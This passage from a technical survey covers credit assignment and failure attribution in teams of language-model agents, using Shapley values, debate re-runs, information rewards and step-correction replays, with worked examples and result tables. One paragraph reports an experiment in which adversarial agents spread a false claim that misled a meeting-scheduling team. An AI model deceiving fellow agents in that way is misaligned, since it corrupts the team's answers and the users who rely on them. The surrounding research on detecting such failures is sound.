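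A fixed workflow can reduce the number of model calls needed to compute Shapley values. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes them for seven agents that trade stocks. Three analysts write reports, three other agents turn these into market outlooks, and a trader decides. A team needs the trader and at least one agent of each other kind to produce a trade, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 possible teams. Teams can also share outputs. The analysts write 3 reports in all, each outlook agent writes one text for each of the 7 combinations of reports, and the trader makes 49 decisions. That is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 model calls, compared with 448 if all 128 teams were run separately. The reduction of 84% agrees with the reported figure of over 80%. HiveMind then rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest value, if that value is below a threshold.

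Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, prove that for teams of four or more members, Shapley values cannot in general be determined from only the scores of each member alone, of each team missing one member, and of the full team. With four members, these scores don't cover any of the pairs, and changing one pair's score would change the Shapley values without changing any of the known scores. With three members, the known scores cover every possible team, so they are enough to calculate the Shapley values.

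Cheng and colleagues studied a search-advertising system in which one model writes five search queries at once, so the queries take the place of agents. They estimated each query's credit with a fast scoring model and compared the estimates with Shapley values from replayed ad auctions. The median cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sets of credits have the same proportions, was 0.424 for estimated Shapley values, 0.388 for each query's score alone and 0.227 for removal credit. The comparison favours the Shapley formula because the reference uses it too. With another scoring model, each query's score alone did about as well (0.603) as estimated Shapley values (0.601).

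The training results are more impressive. The model's average auction value was 60.3 before training. Over five training runs per method, the average was 66.7 with Shapley credit, 55.0 with credit for each query alone and 43.3 with shared reward, so only Shapley credit improved the model. Cheng and colleagues didn't train with removal credit. They use Shapley values to shift credit between queries around the shared signal, and don't claim the resulting update is gradient-correct.

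### Agents that negotiate their shares

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the agents argue about what each one contributed, which avoids the need to run smaller teams. The agents are self-interested and may refuse to cooperate unless they receive a fair share. Without changing any model's weights, the method prompts them to consider how their actions affect others, propose payments before acting, and divide the reward afterwards.

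In a simple game, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 so that another can escape and gain 10. Neither can succeed alone, so the Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally. The agent that escapes pays the other 5.5, leaving each with 4.5. With Shapley-Coop, the agents cooperated and agreed on payments close to this split.

For longer tasks, the formula that Hua and colleagues give is not a Shapley value. It uses the same marginal contribution for every smaller team:

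$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[R(N)-R(N\setminus\{i\})\big]=R(N)-R(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

since the weights add up to 1. The result is removal credit again, and the agents estimate it from the record of the finished task.

Hua and colleagues tested this in a game where four heroes fight a monster by attacking it, healing each other or drawing its attacks. The negotiated shares differed from the expected ones by 1.0 percentage point on average. Without the final round of reasoning about contributions, the difference was 2.4 points, while giving each hero 25% would have been off by 2.0. In the published figures, the expected shares match each hero's share of all damage dealt, healed and blocked, and are not Shapley values. The test therefore shows that the agents can agree on a reasonable tally.

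The agents had more trouble in a simulated software company, where Hua and colleagues compared their shares with a weighted count of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the twelve shares across two projects fell within the expected range. On a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer got 25%, 13.3 percentage points above the top of its range. The programmer, which wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code, also got 25%. In the negotiations, the programmer argued that there would be no app without it, and the technology officer argued that its choice of tools had made the project possible. Both arguments are correct if the project needed both agents, and in that case removal credit gives each of them the whole reward.

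## Valuing messages in debate and discussion

In a debate, the arguments are the work to be credited, whereas agents that negotiate their shares argue about work they have already finished. Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own for one or more further rounds. The team's answer is usually the one most agents end with. Credit is hard to assign because each message both gives an answer and can change the other agents' answers. An agent can help the team by making a mistake that another agent corrects, and it can harm the team by persuading others to abandon correct answers.

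*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measured the harm messages can cause by fixing the evidence an agent had and varying only the message it received from an earlier agent. When that message was wrong, agents abandoned up to 32% of their correct answers, and in 94% of the audited cases they switched to the sender's wrong answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker agent to a debate can leave a stronger one worse off than if they had never talked. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) gives an example of messages helping. In a problem about bees leaving and returning to a hive, one agent forgot to subtract the bees that had already returned, and another left out the later departures. A third agent got the right answer, 75, when it read both messages, but got the problem wrong when it read only one or neither.

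### Taking one message out of a debate

Suppose agents A, B and C debate the earlier problem of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. They speak in turn for two rounds, each reads everything written so far, and the majority answer in the second round becomes the team's answer. A speaks first and points out that 6 numbers are divisible by both, but adds the 6 instead of subtracting it and answers 59. B notices the error and answers 47, and C agrees with B. In the second round, all three repeat their answers, so the team answers 47 and earns a reward of 1.

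There are at least three ways to measure what A's first message was worth. One is to delete the message's answer from the final vote. A never changed that answer, so this means counting only B and C, which still answer 47. Another is to hide the message but keep the rest of the first round as recorded, and have the agents rewrite the second round. They can still read B's correct solution, so they will probably answer 47 again. The third is to remove the message and re-run everything after it, so that B starts without the hint about the overlap. If B then answers 53 and the others agree, the team fails.

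The table adds a second debate, in which A opens with 53 and persuades B and C, who would both have answered 47 otherwise.

| Comparison | Credit if A's mistake helps | Credit if A's mistake persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the answer from the vote | 0 | 0 |
| Hide the message in the second round | 0 | 0 |
| Re-run everything after the message | +1 | −1 |

The first two comparisons miss A's effect on B because B's recorded reply already reflects A's message. They are also unsafe for training, since a baseline built from B's and C's recorded messages depends on what A wrote. Recounting the votes without one agent is sound when the agents answer independently, as in the voting design that Li and colleagues dropped from CCPO. In a debate, the recount captures the agent's own vote but not its influence on the other agents' votes.

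Re-running requires generating more text. Doing it once for each of the six messages takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 new messages, or 60 with four continuations each. It also leaves open whether A may speak in the second round. If A may speak, it can point out the overlap again, and the credit then measures the value of pointing it out early.

Removal credit can undervalue repeated claims even when the re-run is done properly. In one experiment from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), adversarial agents falsely told a team scheduling a meeting that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had believed this, the experimenters asked the agent again with parts of the conversation hidden. With the whole conversation in view, 58% of the answers were false. Hiding the single most important message lowered this only to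 50%. Hiding a chosen set, averaging 8.2 of the 16.8 messages, lowered it to 2%, while hiding equally many at random left 41%. Each copy of the claim would therefore get little removal credit, although together the copies decided the answer. In the bee problem, by contrast, each of the two messages gets credit for the whole success.

### How often a wrong answer helps

Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, tested wrong messages in a simpler kind of discussion. Five agents with different roles each propose a solution without seeing the others' work. A sixth, the integrator, reads all five proposals and writes the final answer. Since nobody speaks after the integrator, hiding a proposal from it is equivalent to removing the proposal and re-running everything that follows. A proposal's value is its removal credit, with the integrator's chance of a right answer as the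 reward.

The experiment used the open model Gemma 4 31B and 1,000 problems in science and mathematics. For each problem, the integrator ran twice with all five proposals and once with each proposal left out, and this set of runs was repeated five times. The two runs with all five proposals had identical inputs, so any difference between them was due to chance. They disagreed 2.1% of the time, even with the sampling temperature set to zero.

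Most wrong proposals made no difference. Of 2,451 that the team later retested, 165 (7%) had looked helpful in the first replay, 151 (6%) had looked harmful, and 2,135 had shown no effect. In the new runs, the helpful group raised the integrator's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points compared with removing the message and by 20.0 points compared with replacing it with neutral text of the same length, so the benefit doesn't come merely from a longer prompt. The harmful group lowered accuracy by 12.3 points compared with removal.

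One problem had messages of both kinds. The task was to calculate how much a rolling mill can thin a metal slab in one pass, given rolls 450 mm in diameter and a bite angle of 10°. Answers between 6.6 and 7.4 mm were accepted, and all five proposals were wrong. One gave the answer 1.73 but included a formula, the roll's radius times $\tan^2 10°$, that gives 7.0. Another included two calculations and gave 39.67 as its final answer. In new runs, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 attempts with all five proposals, in none of 20 without the 1.73 proposal, and in 19 of 20 without the 39.67 proposal. The two proposals therefore have credits of +0.325 and −0.625, although an answer checker would score both 0.

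By a stricter standard, which required the 95% interval for a message's effect to exclude zero, 73 wrong messages were helpful, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Yang and colleagues tested each of the 73 with 20 new repeats, and 34 passed. They estimated that chance would produce at most 11 to 21 passes, depending on how they scored the controls. The effects in the retest averaged about a third of their original size, as one would expect after picking the most promising cases. Excluding SciBench, one of the five problem sets, left 19 passes, below the most cautious chance limit of 22.7.

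Useful mistakes exist but are uncommon, and many aren't individually special, since about 71% of the excess over chance came from pools in which removing any message tended to hurt. The evidence from a second model, gpt-oss-120b, was much weaker. Three of 23 candidates passed, against a chance limit of 2.9, and two of those mainly reflected answers that had been cut off.

The format also caused some of the mistakes, because agents had to state an answer before giving their reasoning. On problems that Gemma could solve alone, 52.0% of proposals in this format were wrong, compared with 32.5% when the agents reasoned first. A message that gives a sound method but a hasty, incorrect answer would be wrong but useful, and teams whose agents reason first may produce fewer such messages.

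Knowing each message's credit improved results. A rule that used four of the five replays to decide whether to drop a message, and which one, beat a rule that knew only which proposals were correct by 1.61 points (95% interval 1.01 to 2.25). Nearly all of that gain came from problems on which every proposal was wrong. However, nobody has found a substitute for the replays that takes less computation. Across both models, choosing a message to remove by replay beat random removal by 2.56 points, while a language-model judge gained 0.04 and a ranker trained on message features gained 0.15. The discussion itself may not have helped. Gemma with five proposals scored 0.30 points below Gemma solving the problems alone with a different prompt, a difference well within the margin of error.

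### Asking agents to disregard a peer

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, proposed a shortcut for estimating an agent's removal credit. After the debate, each remaining agent is prompted once more to rethink the question while disregarding the responses of, say, Agent 3. The resulting change in the team's majority answer is the estimate of Agent 3's removal credit.

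Their method, IntrospecLOO, needs one extra round instead of a new debate. With $N$ agents, $T$ rounds, a question of $Q$ tokens, answers of $R$ tokens and an extra prompt of $C$ tokens, the two comparisons take

$$(N-1)\big(Q+R(N-2)(T-1)+RT\big)\quad\text{and}\quad(N-1)(C+R)$$

tokens. For four agents, three rounds, and texts of 100, 200 and 50 tokens, that is 4,500 for a new debate and 750 for the shortcut. But these formulas count each token once, and a model has to read the conversation again every time it writes. If one counts the rereading, the figures are about 8,100 and 6,450, so most of the saving is in text written, which falls from 1,800 tokens to 600.

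Cui and colleagues compared the shortcut with real removal in teams that combined GPT-3.5 with one weaker agent, Baichuan2-7B. The table shows the accuracy of three-agent teams on primary-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short biographies of computer scientists.

| Agent removed | Test | Full debate | New debate without it | Asked to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
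| Strong | GSM8K | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| | MMLU | 66.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| | Biographies | 59.5 | 46.8 | 55.9 |
| Weak | GSM8K | 76.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | MMLU | 66.7 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| | Biographies | 59.5 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

The two methods agree on whether removal helps or hurts in 14 of 18 such comparisons, including those with teams of four and five. They agree less well on how much it helps or hurts. In the biography test, the strong agent's removal credit is 12.7 points in a new debate and 3.6 points with the shortcut.

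That is not surprising, because the instruction removes nothing from the conversation. The agents can still read the text, their own earlier answers, and other agents' replies to it. In the counting example, if B were asked to disregard A, B would still see its own correct solution. At best, the shortcut does the same as hiding a message in the last round.

These are also averages over 100 or 200 questions, and individual cases may be much less reliable. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related shortcut in which a separate language model predicts how a team would do without some of its agents. In PlanCraft, a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with real runs in 30 to 52% of cases. Most errors were predictions of success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4's predictions were no more accurate than those of the weaker GPT-5-mini.

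### Paying for what listeners learn

In some tasks, a program can calculate the value of a statement without rerunning any agent. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a task for a training method called CoSIR. (They are not the group that developed C3.) A hidden table rates four options on five attributes, each as −1, 0 or +1, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, and the agents talk in ordinary language.

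A program keeps track of what each agent has seen or heard, which is its record $K_i$. It considers every complete table that fits the record and has a single best option. The share of those tables in which option $y$ wins is the probability $P(y\mid K_i)$ that a perfect reasoner in the agent's place would give to $y$. If $y^\star$ is the right option, the team's surprisal is

$$\Phi=-\sum_i\log_2P(y^\star\mid K_i),$$

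and a statement is worth the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$ for the agents that hear it. Suppose a rating known only to agent 1 raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners. Each one's surprisal falls by one bit, so the statement is worth two. CoSIR multiplies this by 0.7, because in training each listener misses 30% of ordinary messages.

This is a true counterfactual because it compares the same listener with and without the statement, and the program calculates it exactly. But it assumes an ideal listener, and a real agent may ignore the rating or add it up wrongly. CoSIR therefore separately rewards agents for choosing well and calculating totals correctly from the ratings they have.

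One message can contain several statements whose values overlap. CoSIR finds how much value the message would lose without each statement, then scales the positive losses so that the credits add up to the whole message's value. Suppose two statements are worth 1 bit each alone and 1.5 bits together. Removing either one loses 0.5 bits, which CoSIR scales up to a credit of 0.75 bits each. If they are worth only 1 bit together, removing either one loses nothing, so there is nothing to scale. In that case, if the message has at most six statements, CoSIR uses the Shapley average, which gives each of the two statements 0.5 bits.

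The first agent to report a rating gets all the credit for it, because repeating the rating to a listener that already has it adds no information. Later repetitions earn credit only from listeners that missed the earlier report. This gives agents a reason to speak early.

Surprisal alone would also reward a speaker for inventing a rating that happens to be correct, so a statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had seen the rating or heard it from someone else. If the speaker has grounds for a statement, CoSIR also never penalizes it for lowering the listeners' probability, because the best option may have one poor rating, and reporting that rating first would temporarily mislead the team. These rules make sense, but they mean the signal is not the gradient of the team's success. The counterfactual for requests is more speculative, because CoSIR values a question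 by what listeners would learn from a truthful answer, whether or not anyone gives one.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks, such as decisions that depend on facts held by different agents. A comparison method, Outcome-RL, used the same training games but rewarded only the team's final result. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks.

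| Model | Untrained | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR improved on the untrained model in all 21 combinations of model and task, which is good evidence that the habits carry over from a toy game. It leads Outcome-RL by about three points, but because it adds rewards for statements, questions, choices and arithmetic all at once, the comparison can't show how much of that lead comes from valuing messages.

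Training changed the conversations as intended. On HiddenBench, one of the seven tasks, the share of private facts that Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. Across three tasks and all three models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. In a separate classification of failures, the rate of withholding information hardly changed (18.5% and 18.7%).

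### MAPoRL: rewarding what happens next

Most debates are about questions for which no program can list the possible worlds. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, instead score every answer in the debate with a verifier, a trained model that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. An agent's reward for an answer combines that answer's score with the scores of everything the team writes later. If $v$ is the verifier's score and $s_{t,i}$ is agent $i$'s answer in turn $t$ of $T$, with $A$ agents and a discount $\gamma$ for later turns, the reward is

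$$R_{t,i}=\frac{v(s_{t,i})+\sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac1A\sum_{j}v(s_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}}.$$

With two turns and $\gamma=1$, an agent whose first answer scores 0.1 gets a reward of 0.4 if the second-turn answers average 0.7. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a wrong answer if good answers follow.

Park and colleagues call this reward influence-aware, but it isn't counterfactual. The agent gets the same 0.4 whether the others improved because of its message or would have improved without it. Over many runs, the policy gradient reflects the difference, as it does with shared reward. MAPoRL doesn't re-run debates without the message. Its nearest thing to a counterfactual is the baseline, which comes from a critic trained for each agent and turn.

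MAPoRL can add bonuses for persuasion, which depend on how the majority of the other agents changes from one turn to the next.

| Majority before | Majority after | Agent's earlier answer | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | $+\beta_1$ |
| wrong | right | wrong | $+\beta_0$ |
| right | wrong | right | $-\beta_1$ |
| right | wrong | wrong | $-\beta_0$ |

A parallel pair of bonuses, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, rewards an agent for changing a wrong answer to a right one, whether that means disagreeing with a wrong majority or agreeing with a right one. The agent is penalized for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

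All of these compare answers before and after discussion, rather than with and without a given message. Suppose one agent of four is right in the first turn and convinces the other three. It earns $\beta_1$, and each of the three wrong agents earns $\beta_0$ for having contributed in some way to the change.

The bonus $\beta_0$ is meant to encourage mistakes that contain something useful. Park and colleagues report that raising it from 0 to 2 improved the influence of wrong answers by 17.2%. They seem to have mixed up two columns, because in their own counts that improvement is for right answers. With the bonus, the majority still switched from right to wrong after a wrong answer more often (3.6% of cases) than from wrong to right (1.6%). Without the bonus, the figures were 4.5% and 2.3%.

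The main training result doesn't depend on the bonuses. Before MAPoRL training, three agents running on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, got worse at GSM8K as they talked, with accuracy falling from 67.7% in the first turn to 64.0% in the third. After MAPoRL training on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. The trained models did no better than the original when they answered alone, so they apparently learned how to use the discussion. They may mostly have become better at judging when to change their answers, with little change in how well they help others.

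### ACC-Collab: steering a message towards the answer

In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) compare a message with an alternative. Their team has an actor, which answers the question, and a critic, which comments on each answer so that the actor can revise it. "Reviewer" is a clearer name for the critic here, because it writes feedback and doesn't predict rewards.

At each turn, the agent writes its usual message $z$. It then writes two more from the same history, one with a prompt that gives it the correct answer $y$ to support and one with a prompt that gives it a wrong answer. The value $r$ of a message is the probability that the discussion will end in the right answer. To estimate it, ACC-Collab simulates one more round several times and takes the share of correct answers. The two differences are

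$$\Delta_y=r(z_y)-r(z),\qquad\Delta_{!y}=r(z)-r(z_{!y}).$$

If $\Delta_y$ exceeds a threshold, the method records the steered message as better than the usual one. If only $\Delta_{!y}$ exceeds it, the method records the usual message as better than the misleading one. It then trains the agent on these pairs with DPO, as in MALT.

The comparison is counterfactual in the same sense as C3's, but it isn't replacement credit, because the alternative comes from an agent that has been told the answer. The average of such differences therefore doesn't measure how good a message was compared with the agent's usual messages. However, steering supplies good examples on hard questions, where sampling from the agent alone might produce none.

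Two other features make the values less exact. Looking one round ahead misses a comment's later effects, and because the estimates are noisy, some pairs pass the threshold by chance. For instance, with four simulated rounds per message and a threshold of 0.5, two messages that each lead to success half the time would still form a pair about one time in seven.

Estornell and colleagues also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner, and these pairings help show where the gain comes from. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, averaged over five sets of questions. DebateGPT trains a single model on the results of debates.

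| Model | Untrained debate | DebateGPT | Only actor trained | Only reviewer trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.6 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 72.7 |

With Llama, once the actor was trained, training the reviewer as well added only about half a point. Some of the actor's gain did not come from discussion, because on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it was already more accurate in the first round, before it had read any feedback. With Mistral, the reviewer mattered as much as the actor, and a second round of training raised the team's average to 78.5%. Gemma's team did no better than DebateGPT and scored almost seven points lower on MMLU than the untrained debate.

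Before training, the reviewers tended to agree with whatever the actor had said. Afterwards, they disagreed more often and explained why in more detail. This change fits the training signal, since a comment that only agrees can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

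## Finding which agent caused a failure

Training methods can average credit over many runs, but a developer debugging a team often has only one run, with a trace of perhaps 60 messages and a terminal reward of 0. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and the message that made the run fail.

### The decisive error

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, where a step is one agent's turn. Replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

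$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

A run may have several decisive errors. If $C(\tau)$ is the set of them, the one to report is the earliest:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)}t.$$

Unlike replacement credit, this definition compares a message with a correct one, whether or not the agent would ever have produced it.

The definition is imprecise about what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means correcting any mistake would save the run, so the first mistake would always be the decisive one. Later methods instead let the team continue on its own after the correction. This makes the definition testable, but each correction then has a probability of saving the run rather than a yes-or-no result.

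### A planner errs and a checker misses it

Suppose the team from the counting problem gets a third agent, a checker, which reads the solver's answer and either approves or replaces it. In one run, the planner forgets to subtract the overlap, the solver follows the plan and adds 33 and 20 to get 53, and the checker approves. With the right plan, the solver would probably have reached 47. If the checker had noticed the missing subtraction, the team would have answered 47 despite the plan. Correcting either the planner's or the checker's message can save the run, so both are decisive errors, and the rule selects the planner.

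The rule ignores the checker and how likely the team was to recover from the faulty plan. As before, suppose the planner is right half the time, and the solver reaches 47 in 80% of runs after the right plan and 40% after the faulty one. The checker never makes a right answer wrong. The table shows credit for the failed run with a reliable checker, which corrects 90% of wrong answers, and with a weak one, which corrects 10%. Credit is the sequential advantage, the change in the chance of success when an agent writes its message.

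| Point in the failed run | Chance of success, reliable checker | Credit | Chance of success, weak checker | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0.96 | | 0.64 | |
| After the faulty plan | 0.94 | −0.02 | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| After the answer 53 | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.10 | −0.36 |
| After the approval | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |

The faulty plan is the earliest decisive error in both cases. With the reliable checker, it barely reduced the chance of success, and the run failed when the checker approved an answer it would normally have caught. With the weak checker, most of the chance of success was gone before the checker read anything.

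### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs on questions that require searching the web or reading files. A program assembled the team for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors. They were at first unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion.

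GPT-4o then searched for the labelled errors in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly halved the trace, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the percentages over both kinds of team, and over runs where GPT-4o was and wasn't shown the right answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
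|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and they came from different methods. Reading the whole trace found the step less often than guessing did. On traces of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the labelled steps. Their totals were more useful, because all three correctly showed that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made the largest number of decisive errors. That may be enough to show a developer where to start.

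Newer models are much better at finding the step that caused a failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of the failures of program-built teams when it read the whole trace without the answer. GPT-4o had found it in 13.5%. In the paper's own method, a model first turns the trace into a graph that shows which later work reused which earlier work. Another model call then starts from a suspicious piece of work and traces the error backwards, moving to an earlier piece only if the trace confirms that the error was already there. This method found the right step in 55.2% of the failures, compared with 51.6% for the previous best, a difference of about four failures. It found the right agent in 71.2%. For Magentic-One, it found the right step in 29.3% of cases,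 level with two older methods, and the right agent in 63.8%, below the 72.4% of the best older method.

Some of the early failures came from how the prompts were written. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps and repeated the annotators' guidance in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from 6% to 24% on Magentic-One's traces, when the model was also given the correct answers to the tasks.

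They also reviewed the labels in 29 Magentic-One cases and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the team had started over with a new plan at least once, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its answers marked wrong were probably defensible.

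Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that a trace may not determine even the sign of a message's credit, however carefully one reads it. Suppose an agent picks tool 0 or tool 1 according to a setting that the trace doesn't record, and always succeeds. Tool 1 might work under both settings and tool 0 under only one, or the reverse. The traces would be identical, but tool 1 would be better on average in the first case and worse in the second.

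### AgenTracer: correcting one step at a time

Testing a suspected cause requires running the team again. Intervention methods change a step and restart the run from there, under the same conditions as C3.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used this procedure to label failures without human annotators. For each failed run:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the run, any error messages and the correct solution.
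2. Starting with the first step, it writes a minimally corrected version that doesn't give away the whole solution.
3. The team continues from the corrected step, and the result is scored.
4. If the run still fails, the method restores the original step and tries the next one. The first step whose correction leads to success gets the label.

They also created failures from successful runs by damaging a randomly chosen step and letting the team continue. If the run then failed, they kept it and labelled the damaged step as the cause. The two procedures produced over 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems.

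Both procedures judge a step by a single continuation, so luck can produce false labels. Suppose the real mistake is at step 10, and a restart at each of the nine earlier steps has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding for unrelated reasons. The method then labels a harmless step as the mistake in $1-0.9^9\approx61\%$ of such runs. Successful runs can also fail when repeated. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs of web-browsing teams three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed with no inserted fault. A restart partway through should vary less than a full repeat, but some of the failures that AgenTracer attributes to its inserted faults may have had other causes.

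The labels were still good enough to learn from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to name the faulty agent and step. Half the reward was for naming the right agent. The other half depended on how close the predicted step was to the labelled one, falling to 61% of its full value for a miss of one step and 14% for a miss of two. The table gives the percentage of faulty steps in Who&When that each model found without seeing the task's correct answer.

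| Model | Program-built teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on AgenTracer's labels | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8 | 19.0 |

The trained model performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. When teams received its diagnosis before retrying a task, their results improved by 4.8 to 14.2%. The comparison methods were two kinds of self-critique, so it isn't clear how much teams would have improved by retrying without any feedback.

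### Causal Agent Replay: drawing the step again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same agent write the step again in the same context, instead of supplying a correction, and then lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to estimate how often the run still fails.

In the planner-and-checker run with the reliable checker, rewriting the plan leads to success 96% of the time, rewriting the solver's answer 94%, and rewriting the checker's verdict 90%. Every step looks like a cause of the failure, and so would a greeting at the start of the run, because rewriting an early step also redraws everything after it, including the step that caused the failure.

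Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step at which redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. After this "point of commitment", the failure is settled. In the example, this step is the checker's approval, so this rule and the earliest-error rule choose different steps in the same run. The choice can also depend on the number of continuations. With the weak checker, redrawing its verdict saves one run in ten. Twenty continuations would probably be too few to distinguish that effect from zero, so the rule would pick the solver. With several hundred, it would pick the checker.

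The drops between successive success rates are more informative than either rule because they show how much the chance of success fell at each step, without requiring a choice of one step. With the reliable checker, the drops are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.90, which are the credits in the table with the sign reversed.

Shah also offers a Shapley version, which holds some steps as recorded and redraws the rest. In one test, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, as with the planner and the checker. The failure rate was 1 when both bad steps were held and 0.09 when both were redrawn. The two steps should share the difference of 0.91 equally, and the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. This test and the others used artificial systems with known causes, so they check the method's arithmetic but provide little evidence of its accuracy on real failures.

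### DoVer: testing a suspicion

Correcting or redrawing every step takes many runs. Ma and colleagues' DoVer uses a model's reading of the trace to decide where to intervene.

1. A model splits the trace into attempts, each starting where the team made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
3. It turns the suspicion into an edit, either a clearer instruction from the lead agent to another agent or a revised plan.
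4. The team restarts from the edited step and runs three times.

DoVer counts the suspicion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little or no progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. In one case, the edit required the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen.

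| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The inconclusive cases helped Ma and colleagues identify the missing scrolling tool and a fault in how the agent read PDFs. After both problems were fixed, DoVer solved three more tasks.

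The word "validated" overstates how strongly a successful edit identifies the cause of a failure. A sufficiently helpful instruction could rescue a run even if it were inserted at a step where no agent had made a mistake. Some runs would also have recovered if repeated without an edit. The mathematics team had failed only 214 of 2,400 problems, so a second try might well have solved many of those. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two self-critique methods, which rescued none of 26 failed GAIA tasks, but they did not compare it with a restart that left the original message in place.

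### How much of a repair is luck

Luan and colleagues ran controls of this kind on 536 failed runs from three team frameworks. Repeating the full run up to three times rescued 6.9% of them. A single restart from a step that a monitoring model found suspicious, with advice about the symptom, rescued 20.15%. Restarting at a random step without that evidence rescued 3.7%, and restarting at the last step rescued 1.3%. Finding the right step and giving the right advice clearly help, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

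A failed run can succeed on a repeat without the original fault being fixed. One team of agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but the pages it retrieved didn't have the data. On a repeat, it correctly answered 30%, but by its own account it was relying on general weather patterns.

*CausalFlow* (2026) is especially sensitive to chance because it counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If a run has a one-in-ten chance of recovering anyway, trying five replacements would make a harmless step look responsible 41% of the time.

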